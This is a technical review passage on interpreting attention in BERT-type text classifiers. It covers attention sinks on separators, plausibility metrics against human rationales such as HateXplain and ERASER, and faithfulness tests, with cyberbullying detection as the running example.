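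Still, the test showed that only one of two pairs of heads mattered, although their attention maps look equally sensible. Two of the 144 heads in pretrained BERT linked words that belong to the same event or state, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Switching off either head did not lower accuracy on any task. Two other heads gave high weights to words that occur in both input texts, and the models for STS-B and RTE did depend on those heads.

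### What BERT does with its separators

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined pretrained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Most passages had two [SEP] tokens among 128, so evenly spread attention would have given them about 1/64 of the total. Heads in the early layers often attended to [CLS] instead, and those in the deepest layers to full stops and commas.

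Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing, and that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function does not apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, the object of a verb attends to the verb in 86.8% of cases, while words that are not nouns attend mostly to [SEP]. It seems less likely that [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to use, because it should then attend to the whole passage, and more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP].

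They also computed the gradient of BERT's error at guessing hidden words with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small. Slightly more or less attention to [SEP] would therefore hardly change BERT's guesses.

This is good evidence about pretrained BERT, but it is incomplete evidence about a classifier. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and predicting hidden words is a different task from labelling posts. The last layer's [CLS] row also looked different before fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues found that its weights were spread widely, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as an even spread over about 49 tokens. They did not test the large weights on separators and punctuation that Kovaleva and colleagues found in that row after fine-tuning.

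Kobayashi and colleagues weighted attention by vector length in pretrained BERT. Their results also support the no-op reading, because the short vectors of separators and punctuation largely offset their large weights. For [SEP], attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tends to be shortest where the weight is largest. The correlation was only −0.25 for full stops and commas, so a weight of 0.40 on [SEP] is safer to ignore than a weight of 0.30 on a full stop. However, *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) reports that BERT heads commonly put almost all their weight on [SEP], full stops and commas together, and that these tokens have small value vectors.

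### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

A head can't decline to attend. Its weights must sum to 1, and lowering all the scores together has no effect, because

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s_1-c,\dots,s_n-c)=\mathrm{softmax}(s_1,\dots,s_n).$$

A head with nothing useful to add can keep its output small only by putting its weight on a token with a short vector, unless the vectors happen to cancel.

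A head that links objects to verbs has nothing to link in "you idiot .", which has no verb. Suppose the transformed vector of [SEP] has length 0.5 and those of the other four tokens have length 5. If all five attention scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2, and the head may add an irrelevant vector of length up to 4.1 to every position. If the score of [SEP] is 5 instead, its weight is 0.97, the other weights are below 0.01, and the added vector can be no longer than 0.62. The attention map then shows 97% of the weight on the separator because the head is adding very little to each position.

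Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*, a name that comes from Xiao and colleagues' work on generative language models. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that when a query matches no token strongly, its attention weight must still be assigned to some token.

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) analyzed a simple task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a marked trigger token and zero everywhere else. The first token has no content of its own. Ran-Milo proved that a single-layer softmax model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention weight on this first token at every position except the trigger.

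The proof is by contradiction. Suppose content words receive substantial weight at positions where the output must be zero. The value transformation then has to shrink their vectors to almost nothing. But the same transformation has to pass on the content of those words at the trigger, and it can't do both. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer forms a sink at some position.

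The argument fails if the weights need not sum to 1. Ran-Milo constructed a model that solves the task with no weight on the first token. It uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not fix the sum of the weights. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained language models of up to a billion parameters with another kind of attention whose weights need not sum to 1, and no sinks appeared. Softmax is therefore at least a large part of the cause of sinks.

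### From BERT to current models

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists BERT and RoBERTa among the models with sinks, alongside much larger and newer ones. In generative models the sink is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share was 73% at 70 billion parameters and 78% at 405 billion. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that first-token sinks persisted in several heads even after the developers added a learned slot to absorb spare attention.

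Further training doesn't remove these sinks either. Gu and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3, in models before and after their training as chat assistants. The share stayed at 99% for LLaMA3-8B and fell from 97% to 88% for Mistral-7B.

Short value vectors also appear in Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in that model that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token, which has the smallest value vector of all. This head behaves much like the verb-and-object head in BERT.

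Researchers agree less about what else sinks do. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep deep networks from mixing tokens so much that all the vectors look alike. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a text for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the start token. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, see sinks as fixed reference points for the network's internal coordinates and reject the idea that they are an artefact of the architecture. I think a token could serve both purposes, though neither would make it a clue to the label.

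Attention sinks that look the same on a map can also have different causes in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to three interacting components and shows that disrupting any of them weakens, removes or moves it. Other models lack at least one of these components and still have sinks.

This matters for BERT, whose attention sinks are separators and punctuation. The translation model NLLB-200 may be a closer match to BERT than Llama is. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that NLLB-200's sinks are language tags and punctuation marks, wherever they appear in the sentence.

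Sinks in BERT differ from those in generative models mainly in what information about the text they can hold. In a left-to-right model, the first token can't attend to anything after it, so a start token that is the same for every text can't carry information about any particular one. BERT's [SEP] can draw on the whole post in every layer. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks in models that combine images and text hold global information and influence the output. The evidence from Clark and colleagues makes this unlikely for [SEP] in pretrained BERT, but fine-tuning could change that, so a classifier's developers would have to check.

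A model can also depend on a sink that holds no information about the text. When Barbero and colleagues trained small language models with a start token always in first place and then removed the token, the error measure rose from 2.69 to 7.56. By contrast, *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that masking the main sinks does little harm to models that, like BERT, fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Deleting a sink and checking whether the output changes is therefore a poor test of whether the sink was a clue, because its weight shifts to the other tokens, as it did in the toy classifier.

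### Different tasks move attention in different directions

Fine-tuning changes the rest of the attention, although the stripes survive. In *Attention on Multiword Expressions*, Zaitova, Hirak and colleagues (2025) studied this change for phrases that function as a unit, including idioms such as "from A to Z" and what they call microsyntactic units, such as "all the same", which fit no standard grammatical category. They took 24-layer BERT-type models for English, German, Dutch, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian and fine-tuned each on four tasks. Two were grammatical (labelling parts of speech and labelling the relations between words) and two concerned meaning (finding names and sorting sentences by topic). They then averaged the attention heads in each layer and measured how much attention the phrase received from the rest of the sentence.

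The tasks about meaning increased attention to the phrases in the upper layers in every language except Russian, where they mostly decreased it. The grammatical tasks tended to increase attention to microsyntactic units in the lower and middle layers. But in Russian, labelling parts of speech increased attention to these units in the middle and upper layers, while labelling relations decreased it.

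The shift was sometimes large. In the Ukrainian model, idioms got the most attention in layer 4 before fine-tuning, in layer 7 after fine-tuning on topics, and in layer 1 after fine-tuning on any of the other three tasks. In Polish, however, layers 3, 2 and 1 gave microsyntactic units the most attention before fine-tuning and after every task.

It is hard to say what these shifts mean for the predictions. Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, a layer that gives less attention to separators must give more to other tokens, and idioms may gain some just because they are in the sentence. Zaitova and colleagues give no figures for separators or ordinary words that would rule this out, and they did not test whether any prediction depended on the phrases. Their results show that attention responds to the task, but a phrase may gain attention without having more influence on the prediction.

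### Telling a sink from a clue

The attention that function words and punctuation receive is a poor guide to how much they matter to a model. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in small generative models by adding a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which raised the average weight on these tokens by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model did not reliably improve, and in OPT-1.3B small gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. A larger LLaMA model got worse, but this result comes from only two runs.

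Yet inserting new commas where clauses seemed to meet harmed GPT-2's and OPT's predictions less than inserting random words did. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, regardless of how much attention they get. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the commas and the random words went into different places. Also, the 16 to 24% rise was from an average attention weight of only about 0.011, and they verified it only for tokens five positions apart.

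A large weight on punctuation or a separator therefore doesn't show that a classifier relies on it. In the post "you idiot .", the full stop has a weight of 0.30 in the last layer's [CLS] row. Three kinds of intervention would be more informative than this weight about whether the classifier relies on the full stop.

One can set the full stop's contribution in that layer to zero while keeping every attention weight unchanged, so that its weight isn't redistributed to other tokens. If the "bullying" score hardly changes, the weight of 0.30 had little effect on this prediction.

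If the score does move, the full stop's vector may have been carrying information about "idiot". Activation patching can test this by replacing the full stop's vector in a harmless post with the one from a bullying post. Both posts should have the same punctuation, so that the full stop itself can't explain a change in the score. If the harmless post's score rises, the vector was carrying information about the other words in the bullying post.

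To test whether the classifier relies on the punctuation mark itself, one has to change the text by removing or swapping the full stops in many posts, leaving the words alone, and comparing the effect with that of equally small changes elsewhere. A consistent shift towards one label would be good evidence of a shortcut, especially if full stops correlated with that label in the training data. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* recommends filtering out tags and punctuation before interpreting attention, which makes an attention map easier to read. But in the film-review classifier that Herrewijnen and colleagues trained on planted "!" and "?" marks, the same filter would have hidden the tokens that determined the label.

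## How well attention matches the words people mark

Researchers measure the plausibility of attention by comparing its word scores with human rationales. For a text of $n$ words, let $r_i$ be 1 if people marked word $i$ and 0 if they did not, and let $s_i$ be the word's attention score. Plausibility is the agreement between the $r_i$ and the $s_i$, averaged over many texts. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, which can give very different results for the same attention weights.

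### Four measures and their chance levels

Suppose a post reads "nobody likes you , you idiot ." and an annotator marks "you idiot". Here are some invented attention scores:

| nobody | likes | you | , | **you** | **idiot** | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Three common measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. *Token F1* needs a yes-or-no choice for each word, so we select the two words with the highest scores, "." and "idiot". One of these two is marked, so precision is 0.5. The selection includes one of the two marked words, so recall is also 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is again 0.5.

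*IOU F1* compares whole spans. It divides the number of words two spans share by the number they cover together (intersection over union), and counts a match only if the result is above 0.5. The selected span "idiot ." and the marked span "you idiot" share one word out of three, so the score is 0. Selecting the top four words, ", you idiot .", includes the whole marked span, but the overlap is exactly 0.5, so it still doesn't count.

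The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) needs no cut-off. It summarizes precision as recall rises down the ranking. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each marked word. "Idiot" is second in the ranking, where precision is 1/2, and "you" is fourth, where it is 2/4, so the average is 0.5.

Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, used AUC instead, the probability that a random marked word outranks a random unmarked one. In the example, "idiot" outranks four of the five unmarked words and "you" outranks three, so the marked word ranks higher in seven of the ten pairs and the AUC is 0.7.

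Random scores have an expected AUC of 0.5 however many words people mark. The chance levels of the other three measures vary. If a method picks $k$ words at random from $n$, of which $m$ are marked, it finds $km/n$ marked words on average, and its expected token F1 is

$$\frac{2km}{n(k+m)}.$$

When people mark two words out of seven, picking two words at random gives an expected token F1 of 0.29. Selecting every word gives 0.44, so a method can raise its token F1 just by selecting more words. A random pair of words matches the marked span on IOU only 5% of the time.

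The share of marked words, often used as the chance level for AUPRC, works for long texts but is too low for short ones, where a marked word ranked near the top by luck raises the score a lot. In the example, random rankings of the seven tokens average 0.48, although only 29% of the tokens are marked, so the attention is barely better than chance by this measure. DeYoung and colleagues report AUPRC for random scores on each of their datasets, ranging from 0.014 on full-length articles about medical trials to 0.594 on short commonsense questions.

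All four measures depend only on the order of the scores. In the example, 45% of the attention is on punctuation. If the researcher drops the comma and the full stop before ranking, "idiot" and "you" rank first and second, which is a perfect result on every measure. A classifier that puts most of its attention on separators and punctuation can therefore still match human rationales very well if the researcher leaves those tokens out.

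### Restaurant reviews and misspelt words

Sen and colleagues worked with recurrent networks, which are an older design than transformers and read a text one word at a time. A single attention layer then combines the vectors for all the words, so there are no heads or layers to choose between. Three people read each of 5,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, decided whether it was positive or negative, and marked the words that indicated this.

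On reviews of 50 words, the attention weights of a network that read in both directions matched the words marked by individual annotators with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.70, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for a network that read only from left to right. The two networks had similar accuracy, at 0.93 and 0.91. In negative reviews, the one-way network's most attended words included more than twice as many positive words as negative ones, while people and the two-way network chose about one positive word for every five negative ones. This is probably because the one-way network's vector at each word also holds information about earlier words, so the network can detect a complaint by attending to a later word. Attention on a word in a transformer can likewise reflect information from other words.

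Two annotators matched each other with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.75, only a little better than the two-way network matched them. This comparison slightly favours the network, because a person either marks a word or doesn't, while attention ranks all 50 words, so the order of each pair can raise its AUC. On reviews of 200 words, the two-way network's AUC fell to 0.61, while agreement between annotators fell only to about 0.70.

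Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, got much better results from a transformer. They fine-tuned BERT-base to decide whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing, and took the rationales from professional editors' changes. The rationale was the misspelt word if an editor corrected its spelling, or the deleted words if an editor only deleted text. This gave them rationales for 1,321 spelling errors and 6,741 deletions.

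To rank words by attention, Stevens and Su summed the last layer's [CLS] weights over all twelve heads. The misspelt word ranked first in 76% of sentences, compared with 33% for gradient times input. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a marked word always ranks first, was 0.84 for attention and 0.41 for gradient times input.

Part of this gap comes from the signs of the gradient scores. A word that counts against the predicted label gets a negative score and falls to the bottom of the ranking, but an editor's correction has no sign. Ranking words by the size of the score alone raised the gradient method's reciprocal rank to 0.70. Attention may also benefit from BERT's splitting of rare words into pieces. Stevens and Su added up the pieces' weights, which favours words split into several pieces, as misspelt words often are. Splitting is unlikely to explain the results for deletions,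 which often consist of ordinary words. For deletions, RoBERTa's attention had a reciprocal rank of 0.60, against 0.32 for the size of gradient times input.

The comparison between attention and gradients was less clear in the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. On five of their datasets, the classifier passed BERT's output through a recurrent layer and then a separate attention layer, so the attention scores came from that last layer and not from BERT's own heads. Attention had a higher AUPRC than gradients on four of the five datasets, usually by a small margin. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417, gradients 0.385 and random scores 0.259. On a fact-checking task, attention (0.235) did slightly worse than random scores (0.244).

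The two remaining datasets had texts too long for BERT, and DeYoung and colleagues used a simpler network. Attention seems to do spectacularly well on them. On the medical articles, its AUPRC was 0.506, against 0.014 for random scores. But this is almost exactly what a useless method would get by giving every word the same score. With all the words tied, the precision-recall curve has only two points, a conventional precision of 1 at zero recall and a precision of 0.014 at full recall. A straight line between them has an area of

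$$\frac{1+0.014}{2}=0.507.$$

The attention weights on these long articles were probably close to uniform.

### HateXplain

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) made the comparison on hate speech, which is much closer to cyberbullying, in *HateXplain*. They used lists of abusive terms to find posts on Twitter and Gab, another social network, and paid three people to label each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. They gave each post the majority label and set aside the 919 posts on which all three people disagreed, leaving 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. For each hateful or offensive post, two or three people marked the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 words per post on average, and posts in the dataset average 23.4 words.

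Mathew and colleagues trained two versions each of BERT-base and a bidirectional recurrent network with attention. One version learned only from the labels, while the other also had a penalty on its attention weights. The penalty was the cross-entropy between those weights and a target, which they built by averaging the annotators' marks and applying softmax. Normal posts have no marks, so their target gave every word equal weight. In BERT, the penalty applied to the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention.

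They scored words by attention and by LIME, and selected the five highest-scoring words in each post for token F1 and IOU F1.

| Classifier | Word scores | Token F1 | IOU F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | attention | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.778 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.468 | 0.118 | 0.747 |
| BERT trained on rationales | attention | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.626 |
| BERT trained on rationales | LIME | 0.452 | 0.112 | 0.722 |
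| Recurrent | attention | 0.369 | 0.167 | 0.643 |
| Recurrent | LIME | 0.386 | 0.162 | 0.650 |
| Recurrent trained on rationales | attention | 0.506 | 0.222 | 0.841 |
| Recurrent trained on rationales | LIME | 0.407 | 0.174 | 0.685 |

In a post of 23 words with 5 marked, random scores would have a token F1 of about 0.22 and an AUPRC of about 0.31. Ordinary BERT's attention scores far above both, without any training on rationales. Its IOU F1 is low, probably because the five most attended words are often scattered, and a single word can't cover more than half of a marked phrase. The ordinary recurrent network has a higher IOU F1 than BERT, but BERT is well ahead on the other two measures.

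Training on rationales made attention match the marked words better in the recurrent network but worse in BERT, whose AUPRC fell from 0.778 to 0.626. Mathew and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by how well the models classified posts, which may have hurt the match in BERT, though it didn't in the recurrent network. They also report that a stronger penalty improved plausibility in both models, which makes the fall in BERT hard to explain. Later experiments that trained other heads and layers got much closer matches.

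BERT became a slightly better classifier despite the worse match. Its accuracy rose from 0.690 to 0.698, its F1 averaged over the three labels from 0.674 to 0.687, and its AUC from 0.843 to 0.851. It also treated targeted communities more evenly. Mathew and colleagues measured how well each model separated abusive from normal posts that mention a given community, then combined the results for ten communities, giving the worst results the most weight. This score rose from 0.762 to 0.807. A related score, which falls when a model labels normal posts about a community as abusive, rose from 0.709 to 0.745. The corresponding score for missed abuse rose only from 0.757 to 0.763.

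Mathew and colleagues also tested how the selected words affected the models' predictions. Removing the five most attended words lowered BERT's probability for its predicted label by 0.447 before rationale training and by 0.424 after it. Keeping only those five words lowered it by 0.057 before training and 0.160 after, so they became a less adequate basis for the prediction. When LIME chose the words, removing them lowered the probability by 0.436 before training and 0.500 after, while keeping only those words left it almost unchanged both times. The recurrent network trained on rationales best matched the words people marked, but removing its five most attended words lowered its probability by only 0.281, and its accuracy was 0.629.

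### Why the results disagree

The choice of head and layer may matter most. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, also fine-tuned BERT-base on HateXplain, but used the attention from a single head in layer 8. Without rationale training, that head's attention had a token F1 of 0.122, compared with the 0.497 that Mathew and colleagues reported, and a slightly negative correlation with the human marks (−0.084).

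The rule for selecting words probably also differed. People had marked 26.5% of the words Eilertsen and colleagues selected, about what random selection would give. Selecting five words per post at this precision would give a token F1 of about 0.25, so they must usually have selected fewer. The F1 is therefore low both because the head was uninformative and because few words were selected, and it is weak evidence about BERT's other 143 heads.

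Stevens and Su also found large differences between layers. BERT's match with the editors dipped at layer 11, where it attended heavily to full stops. SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on academic papers, was the best of their three models at recognising sentences with spelling errors, but its last-layer attention matched the errors least well (0.74, against 0.84 for BERT). SciBERT attended to the errors in earlier layers, so a study of the last layer alone would underrate it.

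The tasks differ in how far a few words determine the label. A single misspelled word is usually enough reason to edit a sentence. A restaurant review may praise the food and complain about the service, so a few words may not determine its label. HateXplain is in between, because Mathew and colleagues found their posts by searching for abusive terms. The three content words that annotators marked most often in hateful posts, two slurs and a dated spelling of "Muslims", appear in 30% of those posts. Even if attention matches the marked words well on such posts, it may not do so on bullying without slurs.

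The overlap also depends on the training text. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025), researchers trained classifiers to identify a cancer's primary site from pathology reports, then measured how many of the most attended words were in the annotators' rationales. The overlap was lowest for models trained only on rationales and highest for models trained on both rationales and full reports. A model trained only on rationales has not been trained to ignore the rest of a report.

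Finally, the result depends on how researchers combine several people's marks. On 50-word reviews, the two-way network in the study by Sen and colleagues had an AUC of 0.79 for words that all three annotators marked (an average of 5 words) and 0.64 for words that at least one marked (an average of 22). The words that all three marked are presumably the obvious ones, so they are easier to match.

### What the marks leave out

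People often disagree about which words matter. In HateXplain, two annotators' selections for the same post had an average overlap of 0.54, measured as the words both marked divided by the words either marked. That corresponds to a token F1 of roughly 0.70, which is a more sensible ceiling for attention than 1. Mathew and colleagues compare the 0.54 with 0.36 for random selections, but two random choices of 5 words from a 23-word post would overlap by only about 0.12. Unless many posts were much shorter than average, the annotators' agreement was further above chance than in the published comparison.

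People disagree partly about how much to mark. Sen and colleagues show two annotations of the same review, in which one person marked only the strongest words and the other marked whole sentences. People also disagree about meaning, with some taking "I come here often" as praise and others as neutral. Sen and colleagues reduced these differences by making people read the whole review before marking anything. In a small pilot study, agreement was 73% with this rule and 69% when people could mark words as they read.

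The marks may also fail to show why an annotator chose the label. In HateXplain, the words in some posts were marked by someone who had not labelled the post. Stevens and Su criticise several earlier datasets for this and prefer the editors' changes, which are part of the decision. Even a person who does both tasks may choose a label on first impression and look for supporting words afterwards.

A rationale can be sufficient to justify a label without being complete. If a post contains two insults, an annotator may reasonably mark only one. A classifier that attends to the other then loses precision and recall, although either insult would justify the label. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales from *comprehensive* ones, which include all the evidence. They collected comprehensive rationales for some of their test texts because recall is hard to interpret without them.

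HateXplain has no marked words for normal posts. A post is usually normal because nothing in it is abusive, so there are no words to mark as the reason. Comparisons with human rationales therefore can't assess attention on these posts, whether the classifier correctly labels them normal or wrongly flags them as abusive.

Words that people don't mark can also be useful to a model. Eilertsen and colleagues discuss a post that begins "Go back to where you came from" and then denies hating all immigrants. Their ordinary BERT attended most to "you", "go" and "back", while annotators had marked "hate" and "all". This is a failure by the usual measures, although the opening phrase is arguably the more hostile part of the post. The same problem affects comparisons that use parts of speech in place of human marks, as some work on cyberbullying does, because a pronoun can determine whether an insult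 has a target.

The labels can be doubtful. Eilertsen and colleagues identified 335 test posts, about one in six, whose labels seemed inconsistent. Leaving these out raised their own model's F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. Some improvement was almost certain because they found the posts by analysing the model's predictions, and they accept that some may be legitimate disagreements. But if a label is wrong, the marked words justify the wrong answer, so attention that closely matches them doesn't count in the model's favour.

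### Trading accuracy for plausibility

Training a classifier to rely on the words people mark may reduce its accuracy if those words are not always the most useful ones. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) measured this effect in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. They combined the usual training objective with a second one, which rewards a model for scoring the correct label higher when given only the marked words than when given random words from the same text. They varied the balance between the two objectives and compared the resulting models. For BERT-type models, they trained only the final classification layer this way. They measured plausibility by the AUPRC of LIME and SHAP scores, so their results show how the classifier responds to words but do not cover attention.

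On HateXplain without the offensive posts, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lost 0.80 percentage points of accuracy and gained 1.11 points of AUPRC. A simple model based on word frequencies lost 9.35 points and gained 6.96. But accuracy rose slightly in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On tweets labelled by sentiment, for example, DistilBERT gained 0.09 points of accuracy and 1.32 points of AUPRC.

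Resck and colleagues argue that a trade-off is unavoidable because a model at its optimum for accuracy has to leave that optimum to agree more with the words people marked. The argument is sound for the training objective, but it does not imply that the model will do worse on new texts. They also picked the nine models by hand after looking at the test results, so gains of a point or less may be partly luck.

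Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds that pursuing plausibility can produce convincing but false explanations. Resck and colleagues reply that they change the classifier and never adjust the explanation method, so a more plausible explanation can reflect a real change in how the classifier decides. This reply is fair if LIME describes the classifier accurately, which they acknowledge they assume. The same reply is harder to make for training attention directly, because that training adjusts the explanation itself.

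### What a match or a mismatch establishes

A match well above chance shows that the chosen attention scores tend to rank the marked words above the others. That ranking can be useful in itself, for example to help a moderator find the abusive part of a long post. The match also makes it unlikely that the scores are arbitrary. But a method can find the marked words without explaining any classifier. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that a simple heuristic correlates reasonably well with the annotations people make when comparing two sentences.

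BERT's mistakes in Stevens and Su's study show why a match between attention and the words people mark can't establish what a prediction depends on. BERT wrongly classified some sentences with a spelling error as needing no editing. In 60% of these cases, the misspelt word still had the highest attention score, compared with 82% when BERT was right. Attention maps for those 60% would highlight the word an editor would correct, even though the classification was wrong.

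A poor match is even harder to interpret. The classifier may depend on a shortcut, but the researcher may also have chosen an uninformative head, counted separators as words, or compared the scores with incomplete marks. The researcher can easily check the last three by changing the head, the treatment of punctuation and the set of annotators. If the match stays poor, a shortcut becomes more likely, though the classifier may still be using the marked words through positions labelled with other words in the attention map.

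## Whether the prediction depends on the attended words

An attention map is faithful if it reflects what the prediction depends on. Researchers test this by changing the text or the attention weights and checking how the output changes. Three papers from 2019 disagree about whether attention maps are faithful, and most later work on this question in transformers starts from their disagreement.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

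The two most common measures of faithfulness come from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to the label it chose for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation picks out. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=F(x)-F(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=F(x)-F(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when we delete the chosen words, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when we delete all the other words, so a low value is good.

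In the earlier example, "nobody likes you , you idiot .", the two most attended tokens were "idiot" and the full stop, while the annotator marked "you idiot". Suppose the classifier gives this post a 0.90 probability of "bullying". This probability and those below are invented.

| Chosen words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
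| "idiot" and "." (attention) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| "you idiot" (annotator) | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The annotator's words score better on both measures, so for this classifier they would be the more faithful explanation as well as the more plausible one. When a method scores tokens instead of selecting a fixed set, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results.

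Neither value means much without a comparison. For instance, Mathew and colleagues removed the five most attended words from HateXplain posts. Five words are more than a fifth of an average post, so removing five random words would also lower BERT's probability somewhat.

Comprehensiveness underrates repeated evidence, as does removing one word at a time. Without "you idiot", the example still includes the statement that nobody likes the person, so the probability stays at 0.55. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the same problem for parts of a network that do the same job.

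### Text unlike any the classifier has seen

A more basic objection is that deletion produces text unlike the training data. People rarely write "nobody likes you , you". If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the drop may reflect lost evidence of bullying or an erratic response to a broken sentence. The problem is worse for the sufficiency test, which often leaves only a few disconnected words. Replacing words with BERT's blank token doesn't clearly solve it, because blanks appear in pretraining but normally not in fine-tuning.

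Deleting an equal number of random words is a partial control, because it also damages the text. But the damage may be different, since removing a post's nouns often makes it unreadable and removing its articles doesn't.

Developers can also train the model to handle missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter text generator that learns by filling in masked tokens at many levels of masking. The model therefore learns to treat a mask as roughly "no information here", so masking a word doesn't produce an unfamiliar input. This is a good solution for models trained this way, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing BERT classifier, because retraining it with masks would produce a different classifier.

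The 2019 papers mostly avoided the problem by changing the attention weights instead of the text. But a trained model may never produce the altered weights either, and this became a central point in the dispute.

### Jain and Wallace: agreement with other scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied two-way recurrent networks with a single attention layer, like those that Sen and colleagues trained on restaurant reviews. If $h_t$ is the network's vector for word $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is the word's attention weight, the output for a task with two labels is

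$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ holds learned weights and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. With only one set of weights per text, this design gives attention a better chance of being a simple explanation than BERT does.

Jain and Wallace's argument has two premises about what an explanation should do. The first is that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with removal scores, which they call leave-one-out scores, and measured agreement with Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that about 70% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

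The table gives average τ for seven two-label tasks. Jain and Wallace report each label separately, so the table shows ranges. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word on its own before the attention layer.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradient, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
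| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | 0.47–0.49 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| World or business news | 0.36–0.42 | 0.30–0.43 | 0.76–0.78 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.46–0.47 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 |

Attention weights in the recurrent networks agreed only modestly with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. Those two measures agreed better with each other, with τ higher by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Attention's agreement with them was no better outside these seven tasks, and τ was about zero on one question-answering task that required combining two facts.

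The last column suggests why. In a recurrent network, $h_s$ contains information from other words, so word $t$ can affect the score through every position:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_t}\,\theta\cdot\sum_s\alpha_s h_s=\sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.$$

This calculation holds the attention weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did when they computed gradients. If the network processes words separately, only the term with $s=t$ remains, and a word's gradient is its own attention weight times another factor. The calculation itself therefore produces some of the agreement in the last column. But leave-one-out scores, which don't hold attention fixed, also agreed much better with attention in the simpler network, by about 0.375 on average. Attention weights seem to lose their connection to words largely because earlier parts of the network mix the words together,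 as BERT does in the eleven layers before its last.

### Jain and Wallace: different weights, same prediction

Their other premise is that different attention weights should give different predictions. If two very different sets of attention weights give the same prediction, we have no obvious reason to prefer the explanation that one of them suggests.

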